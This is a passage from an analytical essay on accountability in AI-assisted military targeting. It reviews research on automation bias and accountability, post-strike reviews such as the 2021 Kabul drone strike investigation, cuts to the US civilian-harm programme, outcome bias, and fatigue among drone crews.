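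The link between feeling accountable and checking emerged only in a later look at the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. It is still the most relevant result for weapon crews, because the participants were trained people whose real work puts lives at risk. Telling pilots they would be held accountable made no difference, perhaps because their job had already taught them to expect it. Officers who approve strikes also know they may have to answer for them, so requiring another signature may have just as little effect.

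A second signature might not help either. Kupfer and colleagues describe another of Skitka's simulations, in which crews of two were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better when the researchers explained automation bias to them and encouraged them to check the system. Prompting them to check without explaining the bias worked less well.

### When having to explain improves thinking

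By the late 1990s psychologists had published many experiments on accountability, with contradictory results. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed them and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it alone or make it worse. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and when they will answer to an audience that:

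- has views they don't know
- is well informed and wants an accurate answer
- cares how they reached the decision, more than how it turned out
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He added that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

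The conditions make sense because they rule out easier responses. People who know what their boss thinks can adopt the same view, and people who have already committed to a choice can look for arguments in its favour. People who can do neither have to work out what a critic might object to, and may find that the objections are valid.

Sign-off at the end of a targeting process does badly by this standard because the officer has usually decided by then and answers to a commander who is known to want speed. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that people at work seldom answer to an unknown audience.

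A military could come closer by choosing reviewers at random from outside the unit and telling officers about the reviews before each shift. Suppose 20 officers approve 1,000 strikes in a day, and the reviewers pick 50 of those strikes at random for a 20-minute interview each. The reviewers would spend about 17 hours on interviews, and each officer would face two or three on average. Because officers wouldn't know which strikes would be picked, they would need a reason ready for every approval. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure.

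### Newer tests with AI advice

The most encouraging recent result comes from a 2017 experiment by Shah and Bliss, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat with an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared when students were held accountable.

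Experiments on hiring have been less promising. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, most of them students, to pick five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that had misjudged three of them. They told one group that the law required them to check the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. This group did not check more than the control group, but another group, who had read that similar systems make errors, did. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, also reminded people of their responsibility, but the reminder did not change the link between how widely they searched and how well they chose.

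An officer who reads "you are responsible" at the top of a targeting screen might also be unmoved. A message such as "This database was wrong about 3 of the last 100 buildings" would at least give the officer a kind of error to look for.

Two experiments measured whether accountability changes what people feel. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz) reports six experiments on office tasks with 1,370 people. In the first, participants accepted or rejected four AI-written advertisements, two of which contained false statements. Some had to check everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit them to a manager. The others only had to do a basic check, with no manager involved. The first group rated their accountability at 6.07 out of 7 on average and the second at 5.63, so even people with nobody to answer to felt fairly accountable.

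Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent about the AI, and complacent people accepted more of the false advertisements. But this analysis seems to compare people by how accountable they felt rather than by group, so it doesn't show that the manager's review led to more errors being caught.

Wilkins told 20 people that they would be interviewed after playing a computer game with an automated partner, and told another 20 that nobody was collecting data. The groups played differently but did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of expecting an interview from the effect of being recorded, because the second group expected neither. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long such effects last. The experiments run for hours at most, while an air campaign can run for months.

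Requiring people to give reasons may not improve their judgement. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, participants had to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. They became less confident but no more accurate. Lower confidence could be useful if it made an officer ask for a newer picture, though the participants had no such option.

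Le and Kunz also disagree with Lerner and Tetlock on one point. In their last experiment, complacent people were less inclined to follow wrong AI output if they were answerable for results than if they were answerable for their procedure. Le and Kunz think that people who answer for procedure may come to equate following the steps with deciding well. The disagreement may be partly about what "process" means. Explaining how one weighed the evidence is much more demanding than confirming that one completed a checklist, and a military review could turn into either.

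### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation. The Patriot crews who had ten seconds to veto a launch were clearly at risk of this.

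Some evidence suggests that observers misplace blame. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) warns that managers may hold users responsible for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system. Users of a highly capable system may correctly feel that they contribute little.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a test for whether a named person is really responsible. The system's behaviour must be traceable to somebody who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who could do neither fails the test, whatever their place on the organisation chart. By that standard, the right person to sign for the building's description in the Minab strike might be whoever maintained the database, not the officer who approved the strike.

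So the objection is a good argument against putting one name at the end, but a weaker one against using names at all. A military could ask for a signature only from people who have the time, evidence and authority to refuse, and collect separate signatures for the intelligence, the legal advice and the software. A full log would also protect the signer by recording what the screen did and didn't show. But separate signatures would spread responsibility over more people, which Cummings wanted to avoid.

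### Playing safe

People who expect blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 paper by Tetlock, explains that accountability after a decision can strengthen biases because people focus on justifying themselves. Hall (2015) lists studies that link accountability to wasted resources, unsound performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

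In targeting, the choice an officer can most easily defend depends on which mistakes are recorded. If officers sign only approvals, one who is worried about blame can reject any doubtful strike without signing anything. That protects civilians near the target, but people may die if the target was a launcher about to fire. If the software records every departure from its advice, agreeing is safer for the officer, who can then blame the system. Sign-off is meant to reduce deference to the software, but in that case it would increase it.

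*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements with the machine, which removes some of that protection. Tetlock's 1985 paper suggested another safeguard, Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", in which people from different parts of an organisation argue opposing cases while the leader's opinion stays hidden. A headquarters could do this before a planned strike, but would hardly have time if the target were a vehicle about to drive away.

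Higher stakes have no consistent effect on how people use AI. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure could make people's reliance on AI advice either more or less appropriate, depending on the conditions.

### Signing by habit

The phone users who stopped heeding repeated warnings within three weeks would probably have signed their names to approve the apps just as readily. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* blames the workplace as much as the individual. When people are short of time, have targets to meet and work for superiors who endorse the system's output, it becomes reasonable to accept that output. Having them type their names doesn't change any of those pressures.

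A commander can keep signatures rare by requiring them only for strikes with a high casualty estimate or old intelligence. Interviewing officers at random about strikes they signed for would help too, because an officer who signed without looking would eventually be unable to explain a decision. Neither measure helps much if the commander praises only the officers who approve the most strikes.

### Reprisals and the blank round

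Recording operators' names may make them targets. In March 2015 a group calling itself the Islamic State Hacking Division published the names, photographs and addresses of about 100 American service members and urged supporters to kill them. A stolen strike log would be far more useful to an enemy than that list, because it would link names to specific strikes.

A military can reduce this danger by recording a code instead of a name in the log and keeping the key elsewhere, for example with an inspector general or a court. Accountability requires only that somebody with authority can identify the person. Bereaved families may reasonably want more, since an anonymous officer who answers to other officers in private has explained nothing to them.

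Some institutions that kill even hide from the people who do it which of them caused the death. When Utah executed Ronnie Lee Gardner by firing squad in 2010, one of the five rifles held a blank, so that each shooter could believe he had not fired a fatal shot. In Japan, several prison officers press buttons at the same moment, and none of them knows which button opened the trapdoor. By contrast, all three members of South Carolina's firing squad fired live rounds in 2025.

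A blank creates little doubt about who fired a live round, so the custom works only if people would rather not think about the question. Each of Utah's five shooters had a four in five chance of holding a live round, and an experienced shooter may notice a difference in the recoil.

There is a respectable case for the blank round in a firing squad. A court has already decided that the prisoner will die, and the shooters add no judgement, so making them feel responsible would cause distress and save nobody. Targeting is different because no court has ruled on the strike. The officer's judgement is one of the last protections for the people in the target building, and an officer who can believe that somebody else made the decision has less reason to use that judgement. A long targeting process can create that belief by accident, since the analyst only nominates the target, the lawyer only advises,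 the commander only accepts a recommendation, and the crew only follows orders.

Wilson's argument about respect for humanity applies here even if naming people never prevents a mistake.

### What military rules require

Published rules mostly assign responsibility for systems and commands, and leave the individual strike to operational orders that are often secret.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. It also requires people who authorise or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for "auditable" methods, data sources and documentation, which concern how engineers build a system more than how an officer used it on a particular occasion. For individual strikes, the collateral damage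 estimate can affect how senior the approving official must be.

Since 2022, British policy has required the Ministry of Defence to establish clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems, and under a 2024 directive, defence organisations must appoint senior officers for responsible AI. NATO's 2021 principles likewise include clear human responsibility and AI that people can trace and review. In coalition air operations, Britain and some of its allies post an officer called a "red card holder". This officer can refuse a strike on national grounds, a power that a signature alone does not give.

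None of these documents specifies what a log of a single strike must contain. The European Union's AI Act, a civilian law, is more exact about software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so police may have to keep a fuller record of a face match than an air force has to keep of a strike.

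### Have records led to consequences?

Records have sometimes led to punishment, but rarely to severe punishment. In April 2002 Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, killed four Canadian soldiers when he bombed a training exercise near Kandahar. The cockpit recording captured a controller telling him to hold fire, and then Schmidt saying he was attacking in self-defence. In 2004 an Air Force general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and docked his pay by about $5,700.

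After the 2015 attack on the medical facility in Afghanistan, the US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. After the 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, it disciplined nobody. The investigator blamed mistakes in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. Israel acted faster after its forces killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza in April 2024, dismissing two officers and reprimanding three commanders within days.

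In all these cases, investigators could determine who did what. Whether anyone was punished depended on how their superiors judged the findings. No publicly known case has depended on a log from AI targeting software. Minab could become the first, since a log might show whether Maven's warnings appeared.

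## Can reviews after a strike give operators moral feedback?

Investigators can use a strike log to find out who approved an attack, but the people who approved it and fired may never learn whom they killed. A review after the strike could give them moral feedback if it showed them what their decision did to people soon enough to affect their next decisions. Armed forces already carry out four kinds of review, each for a different purpose.

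### Who reviews a strike?

In a battle damage assessment, American analysts start with the physical damage to the target, which they can often judge from video within minutes. They then work out whether the target can still function and how its loss affects the larger system. An attack on a radar meets all three standards if it wrecks the equipment, stops the site from detecting aircraft and leaves a gap in the enemy's air defences.

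A civilian harm assessment examines whether a strike hurt civilians near the target, and it usually starts when somebody reports that it did. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) sets out the procedure for the whole American military. Under the standard quoted in NTD's *Pentagon Publishes New Guidance to Limit Civilian War Casualties*, staff decide whether the available information shows that civilians were more likely than not harmed. They don't have to find anyone at fault to conclude that civilians were harmed.

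After a serious incident, a commander may order a formal investigation. An appointed officer interviews the people involved, works out what went wrong and considers whether anyone broke the law or the rules.

In an after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s, the team itself compares what it intended with what happened, discusses why, and agrees what to change. The review aims to help the team learn, while psychological debriefing aims to relieve distress.

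| Review | Who carries it out | When | What the crew usually learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | Intelligence analysts | Minutes to weeks after the strike | Whether they hit the target |
| Civilian harm assessment | Staff at the responsible command | After a report of harm, often weeks or months later | Nothing, unless the command tells them |
| Formal investigation | An officer whom a commander appoints | After a serious incident, over weeks or months | Any findings that the command shares |
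| After-action review | The crew and its leader | Within hours or days | Whatever anyone knows by then |

Practice varies between forces and units, but in all of them the crew's after-action review usually happens before anyone has established who died. By the time assessors or investigators find out, the crew may have carried out dozens more strikes or moved to another unit.

How much crews see for themselves after a strike depends on the weapon. A drone crew may keep watching for hours and see people collect the bodies, while the controller of a cruise missile may see little more than a symbol disappear from a map.

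### How feedback can mislead

An assessment that counts only physical damage can record a disaster as a success. At Minab, such an assessment could have shown an accurate hit on the intended building. Crews who receive only this feedback will learn to hit buildings accurately without learning whether those were the right buildings to hit.

Aerial video can also mislead viewers. In *Above the law*, Krebs (2023) examined American and Israeli military investigations of four operations in which misread aerial images contributed to attacks on civilians. Cameras cover a limited area and may not convey colour or sound, and viewers tend to see what they expect. In her account, this creates an "avatar" that replaces the real person on the ground, who has no effective way to correct it. In Gaza in July 2014, Israeli drone operators misidentified several children as Hamas operatives, and the attack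 killed four of them and injured four others.

Krebs chose operations whose errors the militaries had disclosed, so her cases show that such mistakes happen but not how often. They also suggest that analysts who review a strike using the same kind of video that misled the crew may well repeat the crew's mistake.

A view from above can miss many civilian deaths. For a 2017 New York Times investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians. The official figure for Iraq was about one in 157. The sites they visited may not have been typical of the whole campaign, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it. A pilot who trusted the official figure would have had little reason to become more careful.

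Leaving the dead unidentified adds another error. Many of the Americans in Danielson's experiments assumed that an unidentified person near a fighter was probably a fighter too. A crew that sees six bodies and never learns who they were could easily assume the same, especially since that is the more comfortable assumption.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone fired on a white Toyota Corolla in the city. US Central Command announced that it had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport. It said it was confident that it had hit the right target, because large secondary explosions indicated that the car had been full of explosives. It also said it had no indication yet of civilian deaths. Three days later General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous".

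The New York Times published a different account on 10 September. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Reporters interviewed his relatives and colleagues and obtained security-camera footage from his office that showed him filling containers with water. The military had apparently mistaken the containers for explosives. At the family's house, the reporters found no sign of a second, more powerful blast. The Center for Civilians in Conflict lists the names and ages of the ten people killed, including seven children, the youngest aged two.

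A week after the Times report, General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called the strike "a tragic mistake", CBS News reported. His command now believed that a gas tank near the car had probably caused the secondary explosion, which had served in the first account as proof that the strike was right.

Military records that the Times obtained in 2023 show that some analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, and concluded within about three hours that it had killed at least three children. They could tell from video that children had died, but finding out that Ahmadi was an aid worker required asking people who knew him.

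Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he interviewed 29 people and that his full report is classified. One of his main findings was confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that a strike cell in Qatar had wrongly identified Ahmadi as a potential threat and followed his car around Kabul. The intelligence included eight hours of drone video. Once the cell suspected him, ordinary stops and loads looked like preparations for an attack, so watching him longer could make its members more confident even if they learned nothing new.

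Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that Said also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. The strike cell had not noticed it. Investigators could replay the footage and already knew that children had died, so their task was much easier than that of the people watching it live.

According to Coffee or Die Magazine's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said recommended changes for strikes carried out in cities and under time pressure. He called for a procedure to counter confirmation bias, and suggested a red team, whose job is to challenge the others' assumptions. He also wanted the people involved to share more of what they knew during a strike, and commanders to re-examine how they check for civilians beforehand. The Truth International reports that he thought better communication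 might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the Kabul strike.

Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises these findings as too narrow. Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this "very unique" one. The pressure at the airport was unusual, but crews elsewhere could still have learned from the case because confirmation bias is common.

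Everyone involved in the Kabul strike must have learned the truth, because it was in the news around the world. It got that coverage because the missile landed in a capital city full of reporters. A crew that kills a family in a remote valley may never hear more than the first account.

### The American civilian harm programme

The Pentagon was already trying to build a system that relied less on journalists. Donald Trump's first defence secretary, James Mattis, started work on civilian protection after the 2017 Times investigation in Iraq, according to The Spokesman-Review. In January 2022, less than three months after Said presented his findings, Joe Biden's defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a full plan.

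The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* followed that August. It created civilian harm assessment cells to assess how operations had affected civilians, red teams to help prevent misidentification, and specialist officers at the major commands. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would collect lessons and train staff.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) checked progress on the plan's 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025, the military had mostly completed six or seven of the objectives (the report gives both numbers) and partly completed the rest. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, and the Joint Special Operations Command had begun requiring training on cognitive bias before deployment.

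The parts that matter most for feedback were weaker. Most commands had set up assessment cells, but only a few had practised using them, and the staff lacked training. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for an assessment, such as which questions to answer and which sources to consult. Starting in October 2025, a shared database was supposed to store reports and lessons, but people who tested it found it unusable. So even before the cuts, a crew could not have counted on learning the results of its strikes.

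The cuts to the civilian-protection programme began soon after Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in 2025. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that he polled commanders on three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office near Washington, or close the programme. Nine chose the first, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three. Hegseth cut more than any of them wanted, and by the start of the Iran war the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command had one specialist left, though it had asked to keep all 16 and said it needed at least nine.

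The Army stopped paying for the unfinished database and for red-team instructors, which undid part of the response to Kabul. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Center, which trained 212 people before the cuts, has also scrapped a database of civilian harm records. Its nine remaining staff have developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments, but officials told Turse that they may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Software could help such a small team sort through reports, but it can't interview witnesses nobody has contacted.

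Commanders defended the programme on military grounds. Central Command wrote that it "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", and warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. They may well be right, but there is little evidence to test the claim. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set measures of the plan's effect, and the Pentagon refused. So nobody can say with confidence how many lives the programme saved or how many people have died because of the cuts.

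By late 2026 the programme had been cut back but still legally existed, because federal law requires the Pentagon to run the Center and to have a policy on civilian casualties. In April Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff. WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still considering a partial restoration at the end of August, and no decision appears to have been announced since. Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, report that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting of an international group on civilian protection that it had helped found. Colby's office expects to finish reviewing the policy by the end of the year.

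Colby's memo cites the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay people who were hurt to justify the 70 posts. Those are good reasons, but a programme could do all three without telling any crew what it found.

### Do debriefs work?

There is much better evidence on after-action reviews than on the other three kinds, though most of it concerns how well people do a task. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined the results of 46 samples with 2,136 people in total. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. Both meta-analyses report the average benefit as a standardised difference:

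d = (average score with a debrief − average score without one) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a d of 0.67, and Keiser and Arthur found 0.79. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.67 means the average person who had a debrief did better than about 75 per cent of those who had none, and a d of 0.79 means they did better than about 79 per cent.

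These effects are large for something that takes so few resources. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found similar benefits for individuals and teams, in simulations and real work, and in medicine and other fields. Their results probably apply to weapon crews' technical skills, since armed forces have used such reviews for decades.

But the meta-analyses measured performance and other results of training, not whether people felt responsible for what they had done. A debrief could make a crew much faster at striking vehicles without anyone mentioning who was inside. It might even make the crew worse at protecting civilians if the leader praised only speed and accuracy. The effect also depends on participants knowing how they did. A surgical team in a simulator can see whether the patient survived, but a crew reviewing a strike the same evening often doesn't know who died.

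An experiment could test whether debriefs also affect how responsible crews feel. Organisers of an exercise could place simulated civilians near some targets, then randomly assign crews to a debrief that covers only hits and delays or one that also covers the civilians. In the next exercise, researchers would compare how many civilians each group endangered, how many valid targets it missed, and how responsible its members felt.

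### What would moral feedback need?

Prompt reviews matter because people forget what they saw and why they acted. In August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged the civilian deaths its forces had caused in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Most or all of them occurred in an air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025. Crews may have heard something privately, but any who relied on the official count waited more than a year.

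An after-action review has to take place before good evidence can be collected, so a unit would probably need two meetings. The first would be held within a day of the strike. The crew would record what it saw and believed, and the leader would describe the result as provisional. The second would be held once staff knew who had died, even if some of the crew had to join by video from another posting.

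The evidence at the second meeting should come partly from outside the military. Relatives, hospitals, employers, reporters and monitoring groups can supply facts that a camera can't record. American policy requires interviews with witnesses and survivors only "to the extent reasonably practical". Amnesty International's Daphne Eviatar criticises this gap in InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation*. Outside evidence can also be wrong, and an enemy has a motive to invent civilian deaths, so staff would have to check it as critically as they check their own.

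The firing crew should attend the review in person, along with the analysts who nominated the target. If only headquarters sees a summary, the rules may improve, but the crew gets no chance to compare its memory with what happened. The meeting may deeply distress a crew that has killed a child, and leaders would have to plan for that.

People will speak more openly if their words can't be used to punish them. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs two inquiries. Witnesses in the safety investigation can be promised confidentiality, and commanders may not use what they say under that promise for discipline. A second board collects its own evidence for legal and public purposes. A military could investigate wrongful strikes the same way, with one inquiry for learning and another for accountability. Bereaved families would reasonably object if the military published only the less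 candid inquiry, so it would owe them at least the facts.

Unlike measures taken before a strike, a review doesn't delay the attack, but it can require many flying hours. Half an hour of drone video after each of the 1,000 strikes on the first day of the Iran war would have taken 500 flying hours, enough to keep about 21 aircraft in the air for 24 hours. Commanders would want those aircraft to look for launchers. They could reserve the longest observation for strikes near homes, or rely more on satellite images and reports from the ground.

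### Does feedback punish bad luck?

Some operators will object that it is unfair to confront them with deaths they could not have foreseen. Research on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, gives good grounds for this worry. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked people to judge medical decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient with a heart condition. People rated the same decision as worse when the patient died, even though the surgeon had known the same facts in both cases.

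A calculation shows how unfair that could be to weapon operators. Suppose a careful officer has a 1 per cent chance of approving a wrongful strike each time, a careless one has a 2 per cent chance, and each approves 100 strikes. (The numbers are invented, and the strikes are independent.) The chance of a clean record is:

careful officer: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

careless officer: 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent

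If reviewers took any wrongful death as proof of carelessness, they would condemn 63 per cent of the careful officers and clear 13 per cent of the careless ones. The results are far more informative when pooled across a unit. Twenty careful officers would together approve about 20 wrongful strikes out of 2,000, while twenty careless officers would approve about 40. A commander could use that difference to change the unit's procedures without blaming any individual officer.

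Reviewers judging an individual officer should assess the decision before they learn the outcome. They could look only at what the officer had on the screen and write down whether the checks were adequate. They should also review a random selection of strikes that seemed to go well. An officer who skipped a check and happened to hit an empty building needs the same feedback as one who skipped it and killed a family, because both made the same mistake.

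Blaming civilian deaths on bad luck can also be too generous. *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, by the philosophers Matthew Talbert and Wolfendale, argues that blame depends on whether an action expresses disregard for the victims, not on the result alone. (The officer who wrote *The Triage Trap* is a different Talbert.) An accident doesn't prove disregard, but someone may fail to foresee harm because they cared too little to look. The paper also cites the political scientist Neta Crawford, who points out that civilian deaths rose and fell when American forces changed their rules and procedures. If the deaths had been pure bad luck, changing the rules would have made no difference.

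Talbert and Wolfendale claim that few, if any, civilian deaths from drone strikes are honest mistakes. They also note that each person involved in a strike may know only some of the facts, so their claim is more convincing as a judgement on the institution than on individuals. The institution can find out how often its crews are wrong and decide whether to tell them.

An officer who did everything right may still want to know whether a strike killed a civilian. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to feel something a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. A good review could tell a careful crew that it had killed an aid worker and that it had not been negligent. If the review hid the death to protect the crew from blame,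 the next crew could not learn from it.

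## What can rotation, rest and practice do?

A review of what the last strike did is of little use to a crew too tired to pay attention during the next one. Commanders have three reasons to give operators time away from the screen. Attention declines within an hour on watch, killing may become easier with repetition, and fatigue and exposure to violence build up over months. A ten-minute break could restore attention but would do little to make up for months of lost sleep.

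### How long can a crew keep watching?

Psychologists call the loss of attention during a long watch the vigilance decrement. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, which reviews this research, the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, and half of it comes in the first 15 minutes. The decline starts earlier when the task is harder.

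Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines, and *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) contrasts two explanations. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and make them feel that they control nothing, and which real control rooms may not resemble. If he is right, a better display might keep a crew alert. Warm and his colleagues think automation makes the decline more likely however good the display is, because it turns an active operator into a monitor. If they are right, crews with excellent displays will still need relief.

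Cummings tested volunteers on a four-hour shift supervising four simulated drones, which needed their input only every 10 to 30 minutes. MIT News reports that some people performed well despite being distracted nearly a third of the time, and suggests that distractions may relieve boredom and keep people alert. That could work when software alerts operators to whatever needs attention, but no alarm sounds when a child walks towards a target. The strike cell in Kabul missed evidence of children two minutes before the launch, although nobody has shown that a long watch was the reason.

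Air traffic controllers are a useful comparison because their lapses can also kill people. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on their schedules, concludes that they need a break after every two hours of continuous work. It also cites two studies in which the benefit of a break lasted only half an hour after work resumed. A drone crew would therefore gain most from a break shortly before a strike, which commanders can arrange for a planned attack but seldom for a target that has just appeared.

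### Does killing get easier?

Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, tested whether people kill more readily once they have started. Jarrett (2012), in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)*, describes the procedure. Fifty students, each alone in a room, had 12 seconds to drop live woodlice one at a time into a converted coffee grinder, then another 12 seconds after a short pause. No woodlice died, but half of the students believed that the grinder killed them, while the other half knew that it was blocked.

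Students who believed they were killing put in an average of 4.6 woodlice in the first round and 5.4 in the second. Those who knew the killing was simulated put in about 5.5 in both rounds, so practice at handling woodlice doesn't explain the increase. In earlier research, people told to kill more insects at the start also killed more later, when the choice was their own, but again only if they thought the killing was real.

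The students who believed the killing was real ended up at about the same rate as those who were only pretending, so the result looks more like an initial reluctance wearing off than a growing appetite for killing. The reluctance wore off in under half a minute of killing, which is worrying if anything similar happens with people. But woodlice are not people, and the students had no rules of engagement and no reason to spare or kill any particular woodlouse. Weapon operators also don't choose how many strikes they carry out. If repetition affects operators, the signs would probably be subtler, such as asking fewer questions about a doubtful target.

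It is also unclear whether time off would help. Martens and Kosloff suspect that people become desensitised, and that they kill again partly to justify having killed before. A rest might restore some sensitivity, but it wouldn't remove the need for justification, because the operator would still have killed someone. Littman and Paluck, who study violent groups, propose that committing violence for a group makes members identify with it more strongly. If that applies to military units, an operator who spends two months training with the same squadron might come back just as ready to strike. No known experiment has tested whether a break reverses the escalation, even when the victims are insects.

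### Tired crews

There is much better evidence that drone crews are exhausted. An American crew has a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras. According to War on the Rocks, a crew near the battlefield handles take-off and landing, and crews in the United States fly the rest of the mission. They work in shifts because the aircraft can stay in the air around the clock.

*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 66 Predator pilots and sensor operators a year after their squadron had changed its schedule. Pilots had moved between day, evening and night shifts every week. Under the new schedule, crews changed shifts monthly and had three days off after every six days of work. The researchers expected less fatigue but found no significant reduction. Nearly half the crew members were sleepy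 enough to endanger their work, and about 40 per cent reported a moderate or high chance of falling asleep at the controls of an armed aircraft.

The team also ran four schedules through a computer model that uses people's sleep and the time of day to predict how well they work. Changing shifts monthly did as well as permanent night shifts, provided night workers kept sleeping by day on their days off. Changing shifts every two days did worse, and so did permanent night work when people went back to normal hours on days off. Many parents would find it hard to keep sleeping by day on their days off. One airman told congressional auditors, "I destroy my circadian rhythm to spend time with my kids."

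Tvaryanas and colleagues concluded that the squadron's main problem was a shortage of people. It had 6.8 crews for each control station, when the Air Force's own requirement was 12. If one crew sits at the controls for a whole eight-hour shift and works six days in nine, a station needs:

3 shifts a day ÷ (6 ÷ 9) = 4.5 crews

That left 2.3 crews to cover leave, illness and training. Having two crews on every shift, so that people could take proper breaks, would require 9 crews. That would be possible with 12 crews but not with 6.8.

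Long shifts make matters worse. Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, studied 72 Reaper crew members working 12-hour shifts. The crew members rated their own performance at different points in the shift, from −3 (worst) to 3 (best), with 0 as their normal level.

| Hours into the shift | Morning shift | Evening shift |
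|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 12 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

About 62 per cent of respondents said that fatigue affected their work. Scheiman and colleagues recommended eight-hour shifts but did not test them, although the table supports the recommendation. The ratings are also only opinions, and tired people may misjudge how well they are doing.

Fatigue builds up over a posting as well. In the Predator survey, each extra month of shift work raised the odds of serious sleepiness by about 10 per cent, after allowing for sleep quality, naps and general fatigue. Over a year that would roughly triple the odds, but the survey covered so few people that the estimate is very uncertain.

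No published study appears to have tested how any schedule affects moral judgement. Researchers have compared schedules by how tired crews feel or by the performance a model predicts. A tired crew may well be worse at noticing a child or questioning an order, but these studies did not measure either.

### Time out of combat

Exposure to violence accumulates too. In GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit for Congress, participants in 13 of 14 focus groups said that witnessing or causing violence affected them psychologically. One participant contrasted F-16 pilots, who drop their bombs and leave, with Reaper crews, who may watch a target for 20 hours and then look at the body parts.

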